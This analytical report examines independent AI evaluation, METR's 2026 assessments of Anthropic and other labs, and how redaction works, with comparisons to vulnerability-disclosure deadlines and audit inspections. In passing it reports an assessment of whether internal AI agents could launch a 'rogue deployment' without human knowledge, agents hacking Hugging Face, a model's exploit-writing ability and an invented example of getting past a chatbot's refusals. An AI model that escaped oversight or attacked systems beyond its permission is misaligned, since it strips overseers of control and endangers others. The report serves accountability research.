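The US centre's independence came into question over the same months. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director.

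In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office refused to release the framework.

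*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on 8 November, quoted two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

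None of these reports identifies a finding that anyone changed, and being part of a government doesn't by itself make a tester unreliable. The Associated Press compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars. That agency also answers to the executive branch, but it publishes its crash data, so a carmaker or a safety group can dispute a rating.

Outsiders can also check CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation by downloading the models and running the public benchmarks, which limits what political pressure could achieve. They can't do this for an unreleased American model that government staff have tested against classified thresholds. A reader who hears that such a model passed needs to know what the test required and whether the testers were free to fail it. The framework would show at least part of what the test required, and it would be easier to tell whether the testers were free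 to fail the model if their director had secure tenure and a right to publish. Secrecy about nuclear tests leaves the public in a similar position, but an act of Congress requires that secrecy, whereas the White House could publish the seven pages whenever it chose.

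## METR's 2026 reports, with named developers and redacted evidence

A private evaluator can examine a company's unreleased models and internal records only with the company's permission. METR, the nonprofit where Ajeya Cotra works, has negotiated this kind of access since 2023, when it was a team called ARC Evals and tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later described this work as a pilot of informal procedures, not an audit. Non-disclosure agreements covered the work, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It said that outside evaluators needed formal arrangements, which METR did not yet have.

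By 2026 METR was publishing reports that named the developer, gave a verdict and stated whether the developer had removed anything important. The developers still decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

### Reviews of the developers' own reports

METR's first disclosures about redactions were fairly informal. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed on the forum LessWrong what was missing from the published evaluation of an OpenAI model. OpenAI's review had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato wrote that the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought such a review reasonable for a publication not intended as formal oversight.

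METR then began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, which set out Anthropic's case about the dangers of its models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic sent both the full and redacted texts, so METR could see exactly what the public version left out. In March 2026, METR (2026) again received a fuller version for its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

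Comparing two versions of a report reveals sensitive material only if the company wrote it down and then cut it, so a low number of redactions is weak evidence that little is secret. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a section on whether AI was speeding up AI research, and it contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But METR noted that the section relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, all of which the public knew only from Anthropic's summary. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

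Even so, METR (2026) published an unfavourable review of the same section in May, judging that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR argued that the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. METR had criticised by name a company that gave it access, as SecureBio had done with OpenAI.

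### Four companies in one report

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. All four companies took part. METR concluded that between 16 February and 16 March the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust.

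Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent all four companies a draft as notice, not for approval, and made minor edits in response.

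No company had the right to block the joint report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval. But it acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and explains why in unusual detail.

Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the first piece of its own non-public information. If six companies joined such a pilot and the two with the worst results left, the published report would cover only four. It would give a rosier picture than the evaluator had found, and readers could not tell from the list of participants that anyone had left. Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause that lets a developer block an evaluator's findings, but that clause would at least have made the purpose and dates of the review public.

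METR's confidentiality rules would help keep such a departure quiet. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the work by a code name, so hardly anyone at METR would know that a company had left. The rules also protect companies from leaks, and few companies would share an unreleased model without them.

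Companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about these changes only where it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. Some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims were removed without any note. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

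### Avoiding comparisons

METR also tried to avoid salient comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety. It named the companies but gave its verdict on all four together. Gender Shades, by contrast, put IBM's error rate next to Microsoft's so that readers could see which product was worse.

METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the pilot's design and smaller decisions. This is probably the main reason for its caution. A ranking might also have rewarded the company that kept the most flattering records, or punished the one that disclosed the most, because METR relied partly on information that each company had gathered about itself. Buolamwini and Gebru, by contrast, ran identical photographs through every product.

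Still, the decision meant that buyers and legislators could not use the report to choose between developers, and the companies had less reason to compete on the safeguards it covered. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose, both to the assessor and to the public. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

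### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large project covered only Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates how much faster the company is improving its models now that AI does part of the research. If each model helps build the next, the people responsible for safety may have less time between generations.

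METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data.

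*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations and included benchmark scores for unreleased models and time with researchers who could explain the scores. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view. The table gives the supporting figures as multiples of the earlier rate.

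| Estimate | Multiple | What the range allows for |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | All the evidence, public and private |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| Alternative benchmark analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions about the benchmarks |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 | – |

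The benchmark figures use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR could use the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees to put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. A multiple of 1.9 means that scores rose about as much in one year as they previously had in two.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the result. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, or from an unremarkable 10% increase to an alarming 190% one, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because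 its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

Outsiders with only the benchmark analysis would therefore struggle to tell whether the acceleration was small or very large. METR settled on "about twice" partly because of other evidence, much of which is private.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

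Some of the evidence for this became public. One researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of preparation, which ruled out some experiments, and that AI had made it practical to try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which is sensible because an experiment that takes minutes to set up may still have to wait days for a training run.

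News coverage kept the headline figure and dropped most of the other details. The news agency AP (2026) summarized its story by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That figure and the company's name spread more easily than the range of 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to well-specified tasks, which are harder to fit into a sentence.

### What Anthropic removed

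METR opens the assessment by stating that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The assessment describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in this table or at the relevant point in the text. METR warns that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Some descriptions are therefore vague, but together they give readers a rough idea of the hidden evidence, which is much more useful than blacked-out lines.

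Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Of the four reasons for withholding part of an audit, this is the protection of trade secrets. The stated reason does not concern weapons or the use of the material by terrorists or hackers.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, defended the redactions on X. Brinsa reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

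The second half of that argument is about more than profit. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that the industry must slow how fast it improves its models so that work on the risks can keep up. Anyone who believes this has a public-spirited reason not to publish a guide to faster AI research, and Anthropic also has an obvious commercial one. Both reasons favour the same redaction, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each one mattered.

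Even if the safety argument is sincere, it justifies keeping the evidence from fewer people than in the weapons cases. Anyone with some laboratory skill could do harm with a working protocol for a virus, whereas details of how Anthropic speeds up its research are useful mainly to the few organisations that can afford to train a frontier model. Anthropic could show such evidence to university scientists, legislators' technical staff or a second evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, with much less risk than sharing evidence about a pathogen. The danger would be a leak to a competitor, a real risk that companies already manage with contracts.

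METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Two versions of the August report

On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It covers the August 2026 risk report, which Anthropic had shared with METR in both private and public versions. Here the two versions differed in how sure Anthropic was.

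The public version reached the press in mid-August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products. It also reported that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, which was the threshold in question.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

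METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In Anthropic's defence, the public sentence matched its best estimate, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. But the public version left out that uncertainty, which made Anthropic look more clearly on the safe side of its own threshold than it privately believed it was. It is difficult to find a commercial reason for the omission, let alone a security one. A competitor can't train a model any faster by learning that Anthropic's estimate is close to two.

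METR's figures for October don't settle the matter either. Suppose that Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate and that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. Without AI, the rate would then be 1.2 times the old one, and the multiple due to AI would be

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

If the models are improving at three times the old rate, which would not surprise METR, the same split gives 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1. This estimate is rough because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, and doubling the speed of research does not necessarily double the rate at which models improve. Still, it shows that a reasonable person could put the figure above or below the threshold, which was roughly Anthropic's private position in August.

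Readers of the public version waited nearly three months for METR's correction, which came because an outsider had read both texts and was free to describe the difference. Nobody who had seen only the public text could have spotted the problem, because the sentence had no visible gap.

### The dispute over publication rights

While METR was working at Anthropic, the industry was arguing about the terms for such work. On 12 September, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Amodei's pledge to let outside evaluators examine Anthropic's safety practices permanently. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlighted the admission in Amodei's essay that, although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

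Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, described harder bargaining in private. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators who worked inside one of them might carry its secrets to the other. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from simultaneously working at another.

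The fear is reasonable, since METR by itself works with several competing developers. But if evaluators were barred from working at two companies, none would see more than one developer from the inside, and comparisons between developers would become even rarer. Constant observation would also make it harder for employees to speak frankly to an evaluator.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports,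 that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

Anthropic's reply partly confirms the story, since a right to sign off on a report is a form of editorial control. The reply also doesn't fit all of METR's experience. On 20 October, a week after the Reuters story, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had held the right to veto their review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic had engaged METR before it announced its new terms, and it used neither right. Still, METR did not have the final say on whether its review would appear, even though it was an established partner.

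METR published its own principles on 14 October. They include a right to disclose whether a company has used its power to redact, and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted information. The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments.

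Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Three weeks later, METR released an assessment that included its conclusions but left out most of its best evidence.

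As far as the published terms show, Anthropic had kept its word. Amodei had promised that evaluators would control their findings, and METR did. His proposed limits on redaction let companies withhold commercially sensitive material but not merely unfavourable findings, and Anthropic gave a commercial reason for its cuts. The limits themselves are weak, because a ban on removing unfavourable findings does little for readers when the company can remove the evidence needed to check them. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The speed of AI research at Anthropic is an extreme case, because competitors could learn how to catch up from the same facts the public needs to judge how close the danger is.

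Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how others examine them. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. Until a legislature acts, evaluators have to negotiate the right to publish in each contract.

### What a redaction statement proves

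METR's statements on redaction allow a comparison of how much power a company had over a report and how much it used.

| Report | What the company could do | What METR disclosed about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Withhold non-public facts; leave silently before approving any; no veto over the report | None important to the conclusions, except where noted |
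| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | None; minor changes after feedback |
| Research speed assessment, 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review and removed nothing from it. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, while the November team had spent eleven weeks with data that Anthropic had never planned to publish. Ranking evaluators or developers by the number of redactions would reward shallow reviews, because evaluators with deeper access see more that is worth redacting. A heavily redacted report may therefore rest on better work than an unredacted one.

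Readers learn from a public redaction statement that hidden evidence exists, that the evaluator has seen it, and whether the verdict depends on it. The evaluator takes a risk by making the statement, because an employee of the company or a later evaluator with the same access could contradict it. Readers of the October review can treat its text as METR's complete view, while readers of the November assessment learn that they can't reconstruct its verdict from the published evidence.

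Readers can't tell from the redaction statement what they would have concluded from the missing evidence. According to Cotra, outside scientists generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. A redaction statement is enough when any honest evaluator would read the hidden evidence the same way, as with a log that records whether a safeguard was running on a certain day.

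The evidence at Anthropic was less clear. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. The METR team did not fully agree even after eleven weeks. Other specialists might well have reached a different number from the same material, so "about twice" could be wrong even though nobody has seriously questioned METR's honesty.

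METR came closer to Cotra's standard in August 2026, when it investigated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks the report included enough evidence for a careful reader to interpret it about as well as she could. An investigation of a past incident may be easier to publish than a study of how a company does its research, because less of it is useful to competitors.

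Redaction statements also cover only what the company removed from the evaluator's text. They don't cover documents the company declined to provide, tests the evaluator never asked to run, or criticism the evaluator decided not to make. METR acknowledges leaving some unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report. An evaluator that avoided everything the company might have wanted to redact could truthfully report no redactions.

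Money is probably not the main source of that temptation at METR. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic did not pay for the November assessment. But METR can get access to developers' models only from the developers themselves. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in its pilot assessments, and all of them have supplied access and free use of their models. Any of them could decline to take part next time.

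## Secrecy with a time limit in software security and accounting

A redaction can be permanent, but two older fields, software security and accounting, put a time limit on secrecy. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker in private and publish the details after a fixed period. The US regulator of accounting firms keeps one class of criticism secret for a year and publishes it if the firm has not fixed the problem by then. Both use the threat of publication to get faults fixed while few people know about them.

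### From private report to public notice

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read somebody's files or take over a phone. The usual way to get one repaired without helping attackers is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public later. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that relays reports between researchers and companies, divides the process into six steps:

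1. A researcher discovers the flaw.
2. The researcher reports it to the vendor (the software's maker) or, if necessary, to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. The vendor develops and tests a repair, usually a patch.
5. The vendor, the researcher or the coordinator announces the flaw and the repair.
6. Users install the repair.

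Buolamwini and Gebru followed the same order with the face-analysis vendors.

The steps set no publication date. In its older form, coordinated disclosure let the vendor choose when to publish, and Google's researchers worked that way for more than a decade. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Meanwhile, attackers were finding many of the same flaws, so a slow fix left users exposed even when the researcher kept quiet.

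CERT/CC had already announced in October 2000 that it would publish flaws within 45 days whether or not a patch existed, according to Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets that limit. CERT/CC argues that without an orderly route to publication, frustrated researchers publish flaws themselves to pressure the vendor into acting. It also says that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help.

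### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a fix reaches users in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that people have time to install it. If no fix has appeared, it publishes on day 90, or up to 14 days later if the vendor commits to a fix within those two weeks. For flaws that attackers are already using, the limit is seven days. Google has extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, for which vendors had 216 days.

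By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before Project Zero's deadline. Since February 2015, when the 14-day extension became available, the share has been 96.9%. Of the 1,927 flaws in that period, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, and Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

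These figures don't measure how much of the speed the deadline caused, because there was no comparison group of vendors working without one. Some of the speed probably came from reordering work, since Project Zero understands that some vendors handle its reports before those that carry no deadline. Still, after a decade of six-month repairs, a record of 97% is hard to explain unless the deadline caused a good part of the improvement.

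Project Zero argues that publishing an unrepaired flaw makes little difference to attackers, because a typical report covers only one of the several flaws that a real attack needs, and anyone able to build the rest of the attack could probably find a flaw of their own. This argument depends on unrepaired cases being few and on attacks being hard to build from a report.

### Naming the vendor first

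In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial of publicizing its reports earlier (Willis 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out. It withholds all details of the flaw. The MIT team that tested DNA suppliers instead published its method and withheld the names.

Willis wanted to help companies that build on other companies' software. A chip maker may have fixed its driver, but users stay exposed until phone makers put the fix into their phones. With an early notice, a phone maker knows to ask about the fix. Willis expected the objection that this would help attackers, and replied that every complex system has flaws, so an attacker learns very little from hearing that one exists. Vendors that supply no one else would get unwelcome attention with no benefit, but they accounted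 for a minority of the team's reports. Another programme, Zero Day Initiative, lists even more. In August 2026, its *Upcoming Advisories* showed 719 pending flaws, with columns for vendor, severity and deadline.

The table below counts the reports on Google Project Zero's public lists whose 90 days had run out by each list's last update. The team last updated the list of 2025 reports on 17 March 2026 and the list of 2026 reports on 3 November. The table leaves out one duplicate and one report with no fix time. "Closed" includes the few reports that a vendor may have declined to fix.

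| Outcome | Reported June to December 2025 | Reported January to early August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed within 90 days | 24 | 37 |
| Closed in the next 14 days | 9 | 3 |
| Closed later | 4 | 0 |
| Still open | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 38 | 46 |

In both years vendors closed 87% of the reports within 104 days, below the long-run rate of 96.9%. This gives no sign that early naming made vendors faster, but the numbers are small and the mix of products has changed, so it doesn't show that naming slowed them down either. The lists contain little data on Willis's real target, the time until a user's phone or computer is safe. Google Project Zero gives a date for the first protected device in only 11 of the 57 reports closed in 2026.

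The worst delays were at Google. Nine of the eleven reports in the bottom two rows of outcomes concern its Pixel phones or Android operating system. The oldest two still open in November had waited 231 days. Project Zero evidently doesn't spare its own employer, but months of public listing had not got those flaws fixed.

Publishing a flaw on a deadline can put users at risk if their phones have not yet been patched. Two flaws together let an attacker take over a Pixel 9 by sending an audio message that the owner never had to open. Project Zero, a Google security team, reported one of them, in Dolby's audio software, in June 2025 (Google Project Zero, 2026). Dolby had a first fix in September, and Project Zero published the flaw on 15 October. Pixel phones got the patch on 5 January 2026, 82 days after the flaw became public. Google had rated its severity as only moderate, while Samsung rated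 it critical and patched its phones in November. The deadline got Dolby to produce a fix, but it did little for people whose phone maker was slow to pass it on.

### Flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. In one test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and that the people who maintain the software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it found.

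Anthropic therefore described a few repaired flaws in full, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. For others it withheld even the name of the software, as with a flaw in the kind of program that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems separate. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. To hold themselves accountable, they published hash commitments, which are digital fingerprints of the hidden documents, and promised to replace each one with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

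Anthropic also required its partners, around 50 major organisations testing the model, to keep their findings confidential at first. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that critics thought this left smaller organisations exposed, and that Anthropic then let the partners share findings if they followed responsible disclosure practices.

### A hash commitment, worked through

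A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its string, or to find two documents with the same string.

Suppose an evaluator tests the chatbot of Corvane, the invented company, on 3 March and gets past its refusals in nine of ten attempts. The evaluator wants to give Corvane until June to fix them. In the table, *m* is the report, *r* is a long random string, H is the hash function and *c* is the fingerprint. The fingerprint shown is made up and shortened.

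| Date | What the evaluator does | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Writes *m*: "Corvane's refusals failed in 9 of 10 attempts", and generates *r* | Nothing |
| 3 March | Computes *c* = H(*r* followed by *m*) and posts it | 8d41…f07b |
| 1 June | Publishes *r* and *m* | The report and the random string |
| After 1 June | Nothing | Anyone can compute H(*r* followed by *m*) and compare it with 8d41…f07b |

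The random string *r* stops readers from guessing the report's contents. The report has only eleven possible versions, from 0 failures to 10, so without *r* a reader could fingerprint each one and see which matched. A 128-bit *r* has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the reader would have to try them all with every version.

If the evaluator softens the report in May to "1 of 10 attempts", the fingerprints won't match in June. A match proves that the June text is the one behind the March fingerprint. It proves the date only if someone else, such as a web archive or Corvane itself, kept a dated copy of *c*. Otherwise the evaluator could post the fingerprint in May and date it March.

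A commitment can't prove that the report is true, because a report that miscounts the failures still gets a valid fingerprint. It also can't prove that the record is complete. The evaluator could post two fingerprints in March, one for a report saying Corvane passed and one for a report saying it failed, and in June open whichever suited the evaluator. Findings that the evaluator never wrote down leave no fingerprint.

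### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of such commitments. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, each fingerprint covers a document that includes the project's name, the flaw's location and severity, and the steps to reproduce it. That list doesn't include a random string, but a full technical report is long and specific enough that guessing it word for word is hardly feasible. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the public sees only the fingerprint and a date. Once Anthropic has sent the report, it adds severity ratings and the date of discovery to the ledger. It adds the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

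The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Anthropic promises never to remove a fingerprint, so outsiders can count the entries it has not revealed. This partly addresses the trick with two reports. But Anthropic can withdraw an entry before revealing it, for example because the finding was a duplicate, and the public then has only a fingerprint marked as withdrawn.

The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or listed the fingerprint. Only an independent copy of the ledger shows when a commitment became public.

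Anthropic reports that outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of its findings and confirmed that 94.2% were real. By then, it had sent maintainers 5,087 findings. It sent 3,225 of these without outside review and warns that they may include false alarms.

Anthropic has not always opened the ledger's entries on time, which is the harder test of the ledger. About three weeks after the dashboard's launch, Garrity, who writes for the security firm VulnCheck, counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without being revealed and 168 more that would reach it within a month (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Garrity also noticed that a flaw described in Anthropic's first announcement was missing, though it has since appeared among the published records. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged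 that some serious flaws were past the deadline and still unpublished, without giving a number. Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

Outsiders could detect the delay because the policy included a date and the ledger showed which entries were still closed, but they had no way to make Anthropic publish.

### Why Anthropic shortened its deadline

In the same announcement, Anthropic shortened the disclosure period for future reports from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting on 1 January 2027. Its reason is that different models keep finding the same flaws, so a flaw can no longer be expected to stay private for months. Models can also help write the repairs.

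Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows exceptions, including a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress and longer periods for unusually complex repairs. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch is released before publishing full technical details.

The case for haste is strong, but the same advance in AI weakens Project Zero's argument that publishing unpatched flaws is nearly harmless. That argument depended on few flaws being left unpatched. To Anthropic's knowledge, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings it had reported by November, though many of the rest were recent and some may not be real. The argument also depended on attacks taking a lot of work to develop. Project Zero's researchers needed about eight person-weeks to exploit the Dolby flaw, whereas Anthropic engineers with no formal security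 training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

A short deadline therefore makes sense only if maintainers can meet it, and many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Anthropic says it will include patches with its reports where possible, agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them many findings, and offer free use of its models. If those measures aren't enough, Anthropic will have to either publish hundreds of flaws that attackers could use or miss its own deadline again.

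### Twelve months for accounting firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies on US stock markets. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron. An AI equivalent would inspect evaluators such as METR rather than developers such as Anthropic. Some proposals for AI oversight copy the PCAOB.

U.S. Code's *Inspections of registered public accounting firms* requires yearly inspections of firms that regularly audit more than 100 companies, and inspections at least every three years for the rest. The board must publish its reports "in appropriate detail", but it may not publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls (its arrangements for keeping its audits sound) if the firm addresses the criticisms to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report.

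Each report therefore has a public part about faults in particular audits and a closed part about quality controls. The public part names the accounting firm but refers to its clients by code letters, such as "Issuer A". This protects a client that may have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents investors in Issuer A from finding out that an inspector thought their company's audit was inadequate.

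According to PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, the board evaluates the firm's efforts once the 12 months are over, often after a year of discussion with it. A firm that disagrees with the board's judgement can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a review, which is also secret. If the firm doesn't ask, or the SEC doesn't object, the board publishes the relevant pages.

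For years this happened only to smaller firms. According to CFO, Deloitte was the first large firm it happened to, when the board released nine pages about it in October 2011. Inspectors had visited 18 of Deloitte's US offices and found that in too many cases its auditors supported important judgements with only the client's own views, which an audit is meant to check. The board also faulted Deloitte for having "no formal system" to monitor its foreign affiliates' services, Bloomberg News (2011) reported.

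The inspections had ended in November 2007, so the public waited almost four years. The law gives the firm 12 months to improve but sets no deadline for the board to decide whether it has. The board acknowledged that Deloitte might already have corrected the faults by the time the pages appeared.

The release was not a disciplinary action. A board spokeswoman told Bloomberg News that dozens of smaller firms had kept their registration after the board published similar criticisms of them. Only clients could penalize the firm, and a very large company has few other audit firms to choose from. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Exposes Further Problems with Ernst & Young Audits* reports that the board later published criticisms of one of them, Ernst & Young, which chose not to seek an SEC review. The big firms may still have feared embarrassment, but that is a weaker threat than losing business.

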